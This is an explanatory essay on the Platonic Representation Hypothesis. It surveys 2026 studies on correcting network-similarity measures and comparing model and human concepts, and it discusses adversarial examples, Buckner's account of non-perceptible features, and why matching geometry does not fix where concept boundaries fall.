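Some measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size even when the networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The first is that networks with more numbers per layer score higher by chance on measures that compare overall geometry. The second is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one network has 24 layers and the other has 32, they are reporting the best of 768 pairs. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match tends to be higher by chance.

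Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer match the pictures, and repeating the whole procedure many times. This shows how high a score chance alone can produce. If the threshold for chance is τ and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

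They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image networks and checked how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's ability. After the correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, both standard measures of overall geometry. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

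Agreement about neighbours depends heavily on how many candidates there are. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of pictures and captions from 1,024 to 15 million. The share of the ten nearest neighbours that an image network and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, an image network might match a photograph of a car with other cars seen from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same model of car. The score remained stable when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1% of the collection. Pairs of image networks, and pairs of language models, kept much more of their agreement in the larger collections.

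Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think both criticisms go too far. The ten nearest of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, but the ten nearest of 15 million are less than a millionth, so the larger test depends on much finer distinctions. They also partly attribute the loss of the overall trend to correcting the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, the correction turned a clear upward trend (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When they compared a fixed middle or final layer instead, the trend kept its direction. They regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

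All sides can accept that image networks and language models both group dogs with dogs and cars with cars. The dispute is about whether they also agree on distinctions within a category, where the evidence for agreement is weakest. Those distinctions matter most for labels, because "dogs" and "dogs except Labradors" differ within a category.

### People and models compared directly

Similarity between two networks is only indirect evidence about people. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares models with people more directly. It asked 105 language models to name one member of a category, such as fruit or trees, and set their answers beside older records of people's first responses. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree but 31% of people's. The models' favourite answer matched people's in only five of 14 categories with full human data. The favourite made up 75% of the models' answers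 on average, against 34% of people's. The paper notes that this is not a matched experiment.

These figures show which examples people and models give, not what the concept covers. A model that always answers "oak" may still classify palms and birches as trees, as people do. Of the models' votes, 92% went to an answer that some person had also given.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that people and 21 language models associate with abstract words, sorted into types such as sensory and social. The strongest models' answers correlated with people's at about 0.33, while the answers of different groups of people correlated with each other at about 0.91. The models differed from people in similar ways, so agreement among models can reflect something they share with each other but not with people, perhaps because they learned from similar text by similar methods.

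People can also share a concept that is hard to put into words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) identifies 65 concepts that models could not fully pass on in words. Earlier studies measured human agreement on 37 of them, and people agreed moderately or highly on 76% of those. For example, trained coders agreed well about which television scenes were parody (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). People agreed poorly on some others, such as how original a premise is (0.19).

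### Useful features that people cannot see

Buckner's case against shared concepts starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In a famous example, a change too faint for people to notice made a network classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An altered picture that fooled one network often fooled others into giving the same wrong answer. Quirks of one network's training would not explain this, although researchers at first thought such mistakes showed that networks had memorised quirks of their training data.

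In 2019, experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested another explanation. They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network only on these pictures. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network did well on unaltered pictures. It must have learned from patterns in the alterations that people can't see but that do go with the labels in ordinary photographs. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training pictures, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

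Buckner concludes that a predicate can be projectible without being natural in Quine's sense. Our evolution gives us reason to trust the similarities we notice, but not to think they are the only ones. A network that recognises cats by a pattern people cannot see differs from a grue speaker because its predictions about new cats come true. If Quine was right that science should keep whatever predicts best, scientists may have to rely on features they cannot perceive, for instance when predicting how proteins fold.

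However, such a feature can be useful without being a property of the cats. Buckner compares some of these patterns to lens flare, which the camera produces but which an observer can still use to work out where the sun was. Other patterns may be real properties that our eyes miss. Buckner thinks researchers need a theory of such artefacts before they can tell the two kinds apart.

There is also evidence that human and network perception differ less than the panda example suggests. Buckner describes experiments in which people looked at images that seem meaningless but that networks classify confidently. When asked to guess which label a computer had chosen, the participants did much better than chance with most kinds of image. Perhaps the networks had detected what the images *look like* to us, and lacked only our ability to distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is.

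If networks use patterns that people can't see, their features are hard to label correctly. The inputs that activate a feature might all be photographs of cats, while the feature responds to a texture those photographs happen to contain. The label "cats" would then work for ordinary photographs but be wrong for altered ones. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the term "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the assumption that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They call it a conjecture, and argue that explaining networks by their mechanisms would be hopeless without it.

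### The same distances, different boundaries

Even if the Platonic hypothesis turns out to be true in its strongest form, and two networks place all their inputs at exactly the same distances from one another, they could still sort those inputs differently, because distances alone do not determine where a concept's boundary lies. For example, both networks might have a feature that is more active on dogs than on wolves, but later layers in one might use a higher threshold than in the other. Wolves could then fall under one network's concept and not the other's, even though the networks would match perfectly on every measure of geometry.

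The measures also use a finite sample. Two networks that agree on all 1,024 pictures might place the next one quite differently, so a perfect score would not establish even that they share the same geometry. Landau and Keren add that the evidence for convergence also fits the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Different geometry doesn't prove that the concepts differ, either. Shi and colleagues point out that stretching distances unevenly, without changing their order, can lower the score for overall geometry while every input keeps the same neighbours. If the boundary moves along with the stretching, the same inputs remain on each side of it. To find out whether two networks, or a network and a person, apply a concept to the same things, researchers have to compare how they classify cases near the boundary, such as wolves and porcelain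 cats.
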